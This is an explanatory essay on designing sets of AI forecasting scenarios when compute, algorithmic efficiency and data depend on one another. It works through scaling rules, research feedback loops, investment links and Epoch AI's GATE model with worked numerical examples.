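# Designing sets of AI scenarios when compute, algorithms and data depend on one another

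## What a scenario set is and what forecasters use it for

A scenario set is a group of accounts of how the future could go, meant to be used together. Oil companies, defence planners and climate researchers have used such sets for decades, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now build them too, because nobody can reliably predict a single path for AI.

Most of the AI sets centre on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power and hardware that developers need to build and run AI systems. Training compute, the part used to build a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, according to figures cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and produces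 its answers. Forecasters track them through algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Data is the text and other material from which a model learns. One estimate in the RAND review is that language models will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032.

Scenario planners call a quantity or condition of this kind a driver, and its path over time a trajectory. Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year, and call the product effective compute. Four times the hardware and three times the efficiency make twelve times the effective compute. But the drivers also act on one another, so a forecaster cannot set each one independently and then combine them. For example, more compute lets researchers run more of the experiments that improve algorithms.

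### Forecasts, scenarios and sets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if an assumption holds, such as the chance of that event by 2047 if governments restrict the sale of advanced chips.

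A scenario is an internally coherent account of one way events could unfold, together with the assumptions behind it. It is not a prediction. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, lists the tests that planners usually apply. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It should also be internally consistent, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

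Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of an exercise at the oil company Shell in 1972, the year before the Arab oil embargo. The two drivers are whether the cartel of oil producers holds together and whether the Middle East stays at peace, which gives four outcomes. An embargo needs a united cartel to enforce it, so the consistency test rules out any storyline in which the cartel splits while its embargo stays in force. They write up two outcomes, war with a united cartel and peace with a divided one, and omit the other two as less insightful. One of the omitted outcomes, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was what Shell's own "surprise-free" projection assumed at the time.

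An omission like this is a coverage gap, which is a plausible combination of assumptions or outcomes that no scenario in the set represents. Gaps are hard to avoid in sets that people write by hand, because a planning workshop typically produces only three to five narratives.

A scenario can differ from its authors' forecast, though people often mistake one for the other. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed month-by-month story about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. They explain in a footnote that the story shows roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median was somewhat later. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year but spreads enough probability across later years, more than half of the total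 can fall after 2027, which puts the median later than the mode.

Sarma and colleagues report a standing objection to long, detailed scenarios, which is that a chain of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. For example, if each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Defenders reply that the detail forces critics to name the step they reject. The objection seems decisive against reading a scenario as a prediction, but much weaker against using it as a hard case for testing a plan.

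### What people use a set for

Some users want probabilities. Suppose a set holds ten scenarios and AGI arrives before 2035 in eight of them. The 80% describes the ten scenarios, and says something about the world only if somebody drew the ten from a distribution of possible futures that they are prepared to defend. The usual way to do that is Monte Carlo sampling. The modeller writes down a joint probability distribution for the inputs, draws from it N times, runs the model on every draw, and counts:

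P(outcome) ≈ (number of draws that produce the outcome) / N

The word "joint" matters a good deal for AI. Let C be compute and A algorithmic efficiency, so that the logarithm of effective compute is log C + log A. The variance of the sum is

Var(log C) + Var(log A) + 2 Cov(log C, log A)

If the two terms each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If their correlation is 0.5, it is about 1.73. A modeller who draws the terms independently when they actually rise and fall together therefore gets a range that is too narrow, and taking thousands more draws does not widen it.

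Even a well-drawn sample gives probabilities that hold only if the model and its input distributions are right. Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022) go further in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*. They argue that the outcomes of large sets of scenarios for cutting greenhouse gas emissions should not be read as likelihoods at all, even if the sets were designed systematically, because there are unknowns that no modeller thought to include. They add that even very large sets do not explore the space of possibilities fully or evenly.

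Other users want to know whether a policy holds up across different futures. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, selects contrasting climate-policy scenarios so that financial institutions can stress-test themselves against them. Such a set needs scenarios that could make the policy fail, including unlikely ones. A probability sample is poorly suited to this because 100 random draws will miss an event with a 1% chance about 37% of the time. The share of disasters in a stress test reflects the designer's choice of hard cases, so three disasters among four scenarios do not imply a 75% chance of disaster.

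Analysts usually discard scenarios that contain errors or do not match historical data. Guivarch and colleagues warn that discarding scenarios as "inappropriate" may also remove low-probability, high-risk cases and sharp breaks with the past, which are the scenarios most needed for a stress test.

A third group of users wants to explain why outcomes differ. They need a set that varies the assumptions in a balanced way, so that they can separate the effect of one from the effect of another. Guivarch and colleagues describe climate scenarios that lacked this balance. In some past collections, the only pathways to the strictest temperature targets came from the most optimistic models. A simple comparison of the cost of cutting emissions across targets therefore mixes up the effect of a stricter target with the effect of using different models. The same could happen with AI scenarios if, for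 instance, only modellers who expect fast algorithmic progress publish scenarios with little growth in compute.

### Designed and collected sets

How a scenario set was put together largely determines which of these uses it can serve. In a designed ensemble, someone chooses the scenarios by a stated rule so that they cover chosen uncertainties. The *Polyscene* program is a small example. Abdelwahed and colleagues took six countries, which make 15 pairs. Each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations. They kept one scenario for each combination that the program could reach within five events, starting from the state of affairs on 1 January 2021, which gave them eight scenarios. Five pairs go to war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that went to war in reality by January 2026. The developers published in 2026 and knew which wars had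 happened, so this match is less impressive than it would be if they had made the scenarios in advance.

A rule makes gaps easier to trace but does not remove them. The same program's set about the Suez Canal includes the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

An ensemble of opportunity is a collection of whatever models or scenarios exist, gathered without a sampling plan. The explainer *What is an ensemble of climate models* gives the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project as the best-known case. In that project, research groups around the world run their own climate models on the same inputs. The inputs follow a design, but the list of models depends on which groups exist and take part. Guivarch and colleagues count projects of this type among the structured ensembles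 because the assumptions are harmonised, so one collection can fit both labels, depending on whether one looks at its inputs or its models. In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity*, Beath, Smith and colleagues call the available collections of emissions scenarios "unstructured" and "serendipitous", and point out that public bodies nonetheless rely on statistics from them to set climate targets.

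A scenario database stores scenarios with common variables so that users can compare and summarise them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws on the best-known one, to which modelling teams submit scenarios voluntarily. An analyst who studies the end of coal power can search such a database for coal use and drop every scenario in which it stays high. The remaining scenarios are convenient and often informative, but their distribution still depends on which scenarios the teams submitted. A database can also hold designed sets, because the term refers only to how scenarios are stored.

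### Why RAND advises planners to work from scenarios

The RAND review, published in early 2026, contains the most direct argument for bringing scenario methods to AI forecasting. Large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human authors then checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues report that the drafts contained wrong publication years and some papers that did not exist, and that they verified every citation against the originals. They also state that the review is not systematic. It is good evidence of what RAND's researchers advise, but the original surveys and datasets are better sources for any particular number in it.

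They mainly recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. One reason is that AGI forecasts have no track record, since the event has not occurred. Another is that the forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its probability.

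A probability alone is also of limited help to a decision-maker. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask conditional questions about how the expected dates and capabilities change under a different investment or diplomatic scenario. They do not reject forecasts, and they consider trends in compute and capital investment fairly reliable signals.

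The advice works best for measures that are worth having in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues name technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful whether AI transforms society in 2030 or in 2050. They give strict near-term safety rules as an example of a measure that is worthwhile only on some timelines. Scenarios can show officials what such a measure depends on, but officials also need probabilities to decide how much to spend on it. The review itself notes that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while the costs of premature regulation are real and hard to measure.

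The review offers several stylised positions as scenarios for testing a strategy. "Scaling maximalists" expect more compute and modest improvements in algorithms to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI requires new methods, and their estimates of when it will arrive range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept fast technical progress but expect the economy to change slowly.

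All of these positions assume that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, if at varying rates. Sarma and colleagues state this assumption openly and say that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could end that progress. They accept that lasting stagnation would substantially change the strategic picture, but say they do not develop that scenario in detail. The most sceptical of the paradigm shift advocates come closest to it, since they expect deep learning, the method behind current AI, to hit fundamental limits, but that is only one route to stagnation. A credit squeeze that stopped the building of data centres would first reduce compute and then affect everything that depends on it, and this could happen with no technical limit in sight. An agency that tested its plans only against the review's positions would learn how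 they fare if AGI comes late, but very little about the effects of a loss of funding.

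## How compute, algorithms and data depend on one another

Compute, algorithmic efficiency and data have all grown exponentially in recent years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year, algorithmic efficiency 2–6x and training datasets about 2.5x.

A forecaster who treats these rates as independent can combine fast or slow compute with fast or slow algorithms and plentiful or scarce data to get eight scenarios. Some would conflict with the way developers train models. For others, the forecaster would have to explain why one driver kept growing after another had stopped.

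### Effective compute

As a formula, effective compute is

E = A × C

where C is the physical compute in a training run and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in the base year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, A is 3.

With C growing 5x a year and A growing 2–6x, effective compute grows 10–30x a year. After four years, it is 10,000 to 810,000 times its starting level. The top of that range is 81 (3⁴) times the bottom, entirely because of uncertainty about efficiency.

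The growth rate of compute is uncertain too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a 90% interval of 1.5–11.8x a year for 2022–2024. Most figures on the largest training runs in that period are informal estimates. Projected increases also depend on the starting date. Bengio and colleagues give both a 125-fold and a roughly 3,000-fold increase in training compute by 2030, which correspond to three and five years of growth at 5x a year.

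Authors also differ in which factors they multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, multiplies 1.5x a year for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for rising investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 4.5x for compute by 3x for algorithms. They then multiply by another 3x for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as tool use and better prompting, which takes the total above 30x a year. That last factor is an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic. Two scenario sets can therefore appear to disagree about the future when they differ only in what they count as algorithmic progress.

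Newer estimates of efficiency gains tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They describe their efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Genewein and colleagues cite the result as a gain of about 6x a year.

The formula leaves out data and treats ten times the hardware as equal to a tenfold gain in efficiency. This equivalence is reasonable for small changes from the present mix. But MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that the inputs to training are complementary, so it is not safe to extrapolate a gain in one alone over many orders of magnitude.

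### Data and compute

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best way to use a larger budget is to increase parameters and data by the same factor, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. If each grows by a factor of k, compute grows by a factor of k², so the optimal amount of data grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows 5x a year, the optimal amount of data grows about 2.2x a year.

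The observed growth in data of 2.5x a year is close to the 2.2x that the rule requires. Over four years, the rule requires 25 times the data, and the observed trend would supply 39 times. But the stock of high-quality text is limited. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, and say that the datasets of existing models are approaching this limit. A developer who had already used half of the stock would exhaust it in about ten months at 2.2x a year.

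A scenario with 5x compute and no growth in data is still possible, because the rule describes an optimum and developers can depart from it, but they would lose efficiency. Until 2022 many in the field followed an earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, that increased data more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that switching to the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, assuming that developers had followed the old rule. A designer who sets data growth to zero should therefore also lower the efficiency rate, or explain what replaced the missing text.

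### Algorithms and the scale of training

Most forecasts assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance by the same factor at any scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues defined that factor as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C).

They began with small Transformers, the design behind current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, normalisation or optimiser, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a set performance level. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7x improvement in efficiency over the older LSTM design, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x more efficient. So algorithmic improvements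 depend on one another as well as on compute, and a modeller who multiplies separately measured gains will overstate the total.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 7.9x more efficient at an easy performance target and 29x more efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. They then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 trend value for notable models, although the largest runs were already far bigger. At that scale, they attribute a 352x gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. With 3.7x from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6x from improvements that do not depend on scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when gains are measured in logarithms. At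 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the compute assumed for 2023, the total gain could be only 20x.

When compute growth slows, measured algorithmic progress can slow too, even if research doesn't change. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger modern Transformers with an LSTM baseline and find that the measured gain grows 63% a year, entirely from using the same method at larger scale. If the gain follows a simple power of compute, and compute grows 4.1x a year as they assume, the exponent is about 0.35. Cutting compute growth to 2x a year would then reduce the measured "algorithmic progress" to about 27% a year with no change in research.

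The study's main weakness is its extrapolation from tiny models, because a small error in a fitted exponent grows large over several orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the exponent gap varies by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to such errors. The study did not test changes in training data or innovations after 2023, such as reasoning models. It also leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained between its total and the 22,000x gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 from historical models. Genewein and colleagues, citing other work, attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. If they are right, slower compute growth would reduce algorithmic progress less than the study suggests.

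### Experiments, researchers and compute

Algorithms also depend on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. In 2024, final training runs took an estimated 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, and experiments took the other 90%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports this estimate and similar ratios for Chinese companies.

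How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely replace the other; if σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and a company gets ten times as many researchers with the same compute. Its effective research effort rises about 4.6x if σ = 2.58 and not at all if σ = 0.

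Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024 on headcount, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. On this basis they estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

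Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, each useful experiment gets more expensive, even though a unit of compute gets cheaper. The specification therefore divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. With this change, the estimate falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements.

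This data makes it hard to choose between the two specifications. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year. In the frontier specification, this assumption holds the number of possible experiments constant and puts the same compute series on both sides of the regression. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The baseline has better data, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed its answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

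This disagreement matters because σ helps determine which scenarios are coherent. Suppose that, in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI systems become able to replace human researchers while compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, software progress could accelerate itself until it became explosive, provided that new ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, progress fizzles out unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. A scenario with fast algorithmic progress and fixed compute is therefore coherent under one of their specifications and nearly contradictory under the other. A scenario set should probably include it and state the assumption about σ.

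### AI that does research and makes data

Until a few years ago, the influence ran mainly from compute, algorithms and data to AI capability, but capability now affects them too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from pasting short snippets from chatbots in 2023–2025 to using agents that write and edit whole files. The company therefore now uses some of its compute for work that researchers used to do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August.

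Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, worked out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They express each link as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

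They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built by the same method as the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, so the return is 1. For the last link they use 6.5, which means that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle link then has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point of capability must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

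On these numbers the product is about 0.59, which is below 1, so the loop is not self-sustaining. It is still strong enough to matter to a forecaster. If the elasticities stayed constant, growth in staff and experimental compute would eventually produce about 2.4 times as much efficiency growth as it would without the loop, since 1/(1 − 0.59) is about 2.4.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list published rates from 3x a year for pre-training (the main training run) to 10x for all improvements combined. Using 10x instead of 3x, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. Using the 2.1x of Gundlach and colleagues raises it to about 23%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, now that companies spend so much compute on coding agents, and that would raise the threshold. The 9%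 is based on self-reports, which range from 1.4–2x in a survey of technical workers to about 4x in Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements matter, and is weak evidence about whether acceleration is near.

A loop can also be strong for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, however fast that improvement was. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more resources to test. This unevenness would produce spurts of growth.

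*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the effect of AI on research differently, into efficiency gains, which yield more AI research work from the same chips, and capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The model excludes shortages of training and experimental compute by design, so anyone who builds a scenario on its results must assume that neither occurs.

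AI also produces data. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose solutions, a program can check them, and developers can train the next model on the ones that pass. Bengio and colleagues report that recent reasoning models learned from millions of such self-generated chains of reasoning. Where answers are hard to check, as in strategic planning or creative writing, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Synthetic data loosens the limit on text in some subjects, but it also makes data more dependent on the compute needed to generate it and on the quality of existing models.

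### Revenue, investment and compute

Growth in training compute depends on spending as well as hardware. The hardware figures from Genewein and colleagues imply that a dollar buys about 1.5x as much compute each year as the year before. For training compute to grow 5x a year, spending on the largest runs must grow about 3.3x a year, unless the runs also get longer. Bengio and colleagues put the compute bill for a frontier run at about $500 million. At 3.3x a year, that bill would reach about $18 billion after three years.

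Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around 3x a year for AI companies, which is close to the required rate. But they point out that companies finance most of their spending on the strength of investors' expectations, and much less of it from current revenue. Compute growth therefore depends partly on what investors believe about future AI. It can outpace growth in AI revenue for some years, but it can also stop abruptly if investors change their minds. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the investments fail to generate revenue, training compute would grow much more slowly and further gains would have to come mainly from algorithms. Algorithmic progress might well slow too, given the share of compute that goes to experiments.

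The link from capability to revenue is poorly measured. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI could also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at work that customers pay for. The software loop would then speed up while the financial loop did not, and compute would stay limited.

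### What correlation does to the range

Several of these links make compute and algorithmic progress rise or fall together. More compute allows more experiments, methods like the Transformer gain more at larger scale, and optimistic investors pay for both chips and researchers. Other links make one rise as the other falls. With a fixed stock of chips, a larger final training run leaves less compute for experiments. A shortage of compute may also lead researchers to concentrate on efficiency.

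Measurement errors can also create a negative correlation. Analysts infer efficiency from the performance that compute doesn't explain. If they overestimate the compute behind a model, they underestimate its efficiency, so the two errors partly cancel when compute and efficiency are multiplied.

When the yearly growth rates of compute and efficiency, in logarithms, each have standard deviation s and their correlation is r, the variance formula for a sum gives a standard deviation of

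s × √(2(1 + r))

The table applies this to a central case in which compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. With s at 0.2 in base-10 logarithms, one standard deviation multiplies or divides each yearly rate by about 1.6. The last column assumes that the yearly rate stays constant for four years.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the sum | Yearly growth within one standard deviation | Four-year total: top of the range divided by the centre |
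|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.63s | 11–20x | 3 |
| 0 | 1.41s | 8–29x | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1.90s | 6–36x | 33 |

Drawing values for compute, algorithms and data independently gives the middle row. If the true correlation is positive, the resulting scenarios omit the boom in which all three accelerate and the bust in which all three slow. If it is negative, the scenarios span too wide a range, and the extreme ones combine conditions that rarely occur together.

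Nobody in this literature has reliably estimated r, and the historical record is hard to use because compute and efficiency both rose steadily over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this overlap could reduce estimated efficiency gains about tenfold.

Even a good estimate of the correlation r would not be enough to test a policy. Suppose the correlation between compute and algorithmic progress is 0.8. If they moved together only because investors funded both, a government cap on chips would slow compute but might not slow algorithmic progress. If they moved together because experiments need chips, the cap would slow both. A modeller therefore needs to specify which driver affects which, either with equations that model the drivers together, as in the GATE model from the research institute Epoch AI, or with expert scores of how far each condition favours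 another.

### Two scenarios with the same compute growth

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use two scenarios to isolate one link. They give average yearly growth rates over the coming decade with and without a software feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

| | Current rate | Moderate scenario (no feedback loop) | Rapid scenario (software feedback loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
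| Training compute | 4.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x | 8x |
| Compute for running models | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | at least 12x | at least 50x |

The last row is roughly the product of the three above it and represents the total research work AI systems can do. Training compute grows 10,000x over the decade in both scenarios, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power supply and other physical limits to constrain it at about that point. Efficiency grows 1,000x in the moderate scenario and a billionfold in the rapid one. Any difference in outcome must therefore come from the feedback loop, so the pair is useful for explaining why forecasts differ.

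MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the moderate scenario's efficiency figure entirely from its compute figure. In recent years compute has grown 4.5x for every 3x in efficiency, so they assume that each further tenfold increase in compute brings about 5.4x in efficiency. Four such increases give 835x, which they round to 1,000x. The rapid scenario adds a factor of a million from AI research that needs no extra training compute. That gain is plausible if researchers and compute are substitutes, but very doubtful if they are complements.

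MacAskill and Moorhouse do not apply this rule throughout the paper. They also give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In the conservative one, training compute stops growing but efficiency still improves 2.5x a year, whereas the earlier rule would give no improvement. They could defend the change because a growing population of AI researchers would by then be looking for better algorithms, but this defence again depends on how much those researchers could achieve without more compute for experiments.

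Neither scenario for the coming decade includes the financial link between algorithms and compute. Algorithms that improve 8x a year would presumably make AI more useful and bring in revenue for more chips and power stations, but in the scenario with that rate, compute grows no faster than in the moderate case. Both scenarios also leave out an early collapse of investment, as do the positions in the RAND review.

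## Epoch AI's GATE: one model that moves the drivers together

MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the growth rate of each driver themselves, whereas GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates those rates from equations that link compute and algorithms to the world economy. It is an integrated assessment model, the kind climate economists use to represent a physical system and the economy in one set of equations. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in the paper *GATE*, and their institute, Epoch AI, offers an online version in which anyone can change the parameters.

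The model is a loop. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The default values below come from Epoch AI's documentation unless attributed to the paper.

### From investment to effective compute

GATE applies the formula for effective compute to the world's whole stock of AI chips, not to a single training run:

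E = A × Q

Here Q is the number of operations these chips can perform in a year, and algorithmic efficiency, A, is 1 at the start of 2025. Spending on chips, better chip designs or better algorithms can raise E.

Chips cost more the faster the world tries to add them, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. Let V be the cost of the existing stock at today's chip price, and x the yearly additions as a share of that stock. The spending needed is

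V × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8

Adding half the existing stock of chips in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price of those chips, and adding as many as already exist costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock also wears out each year.

Algorithms improve through spending on software research, R:

yearly growth of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ × (share of the distance to the ceiling still left)

The constant θ sets the starting growth rate to 70% a year. The exponent λ is 0.14, so ten times the spending raises the growth rate by only 38%. Because φ is positive, growth also slows as A rises and ideas get harder to find. The model uses the logarithmic distance between A and its ceiling of 10,000, so approaching the ceiling is enough on its own to halve the growth rate by the time A reaches 100.

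An equation of the same form governs how many operations a dollar of hardware can perform. But better algorithms make every chip already in use more effective, while a better chip design affects only the chips that people buy afterwards.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE divides each year's effective compute between training and running models. It adds the training share to a cumulative total, C, as if the world trained a single model continuously. Using more compute to run a model can substitute for some training compute. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to run it is equivalent to ten times the training compute, and the maximum increase of 100,000-fold is equivalent to about 316 times. The best available system therefore performs as if its training compute were M = 316 × C.

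A simple formula converts M into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log M − 30.6) / 5.9

The logarithm is to base 10, and the formula applies when M is between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5 operations. AI can do 10% of tasks below that range and all of them above it. Within the range, each tenfold increase in M adds about 15 percentage points. The upper end comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based the estimate partly on the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible for the upper end.

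Doing a task also takes runtime compute. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person's work for a year. That requirement ranges from 10^15 operations for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. If the model was trained with only a tenth of the compute a task calls for, the task needs 100 times as much runtime compute. AI may therefore be able to do a task long before anyone would pay to use it for that task.

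### From automated tasks back to investment

World output, Y, depends on labour and ordinary capital, K:

Y = constant × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W combines the work that people and AI do on every task. If w_i is the work done on task i, then

W = (∫ w_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

A negative ρ makes the tasks complements. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on 40% of tasks and all human workers move to the other 60%. W then rises to only 3.7 times its level without automation, because human work still limits the remaining tasks. Economists call this drag on growth a Baumol effect.

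In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to reinvest in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also splits compute between training AI and running it. All these choices aim to maximise the discounted value of consumption over many decades. In the default version, the planner knows from the start how much compute it will take to automate every task, and invests heavily in advance.

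Two budgets keep the drivers in a run consistent. Consumption and all investment must fit within output, and training and running AI models must fit within effective compute. A user cannot expand the stock of chips tenfold without the output to pay for it. The drivers also affect one another. Faster algorithms change the return on every chip, so the planner chooses a new level of chip spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios left out this link.

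This consistency covers only the links in the model's equations. Software research in GATE needs money but no chips, and the model allocates no compute to experiments. Erdil and colleagues suggest using GATE to study taxes on hardware and caps on training runs. In those simulations, scarce chips would slow algorithmic progress only by reducing the money available for research. If researchers need large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two results suggests, the model would understate the policy's effect.

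### One changed parameter, followed round the loop

By default, software progress starts at 70% a year, which doubles A about every 16 months. At the fast end of Epoch AI's range, A doubles every 8 months. The table shows the effect of shifting from 16 to 8 months by working through the default equations one link at a time, whereas the full model would solve for everything at once. The table holds research spending constant for the first five years and assumes that AI labour is plentiful and that the planner invests the same share of output in both cases.

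| Link | Default | Faster algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| A after five years | 9.4 | 52 |
| Tasks AI can do, at the time when the default reaches 40% | 40% | 51% |
| Output from the same capital | 1 | 1.38 |
| Chips added in a year, as a share of the stock | 100% | 112% |
| Growth rate of A, from extra research money alone | 1 | 1.05 |

The faster run ends with 5.6 times the default run's algorithmic efficiency. At constant growth rates the gap would have been nearly thirteenfold, but the faster run uses up the easy ideas sooner and gets closer to the ceiling. The efficiency gain applies to all existing chips, so effective compute is also 5.6 times as high. The ratio for the training total is slightly lower because that total includes earlier years, when the gap was smaller. If the training total is five times the default run's, AI can do about 11 percentage points more of the economy's tasks.

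Output and investment are then up to 38% higher. The extra investment buys only 12% more chips, because rapid expansion is very expensive, and speeds up software research by about 5%. The first round of feedback therefore raises output considerably but adds little further compute. Even weak feedback compounds over several decades, however, and the planner would also reconsider how much to invest.

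### Making a set of scenarios

To make a scenario set, a user changes one or more parameters, saves each run and compares the results. Erdil and colleagues suggest several contrasts, such as abrupt versus gradual automation, or fast software progress with stagnant hardware. Users can also choose presets that set the parameters to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values.

A bundle that sets every parameter to its 95th percentile may describe a world with far less than a 5% chance of occurring. If two independent parameters each have a 5% chance of exceeding some value, the chance that both do is 0.25%.

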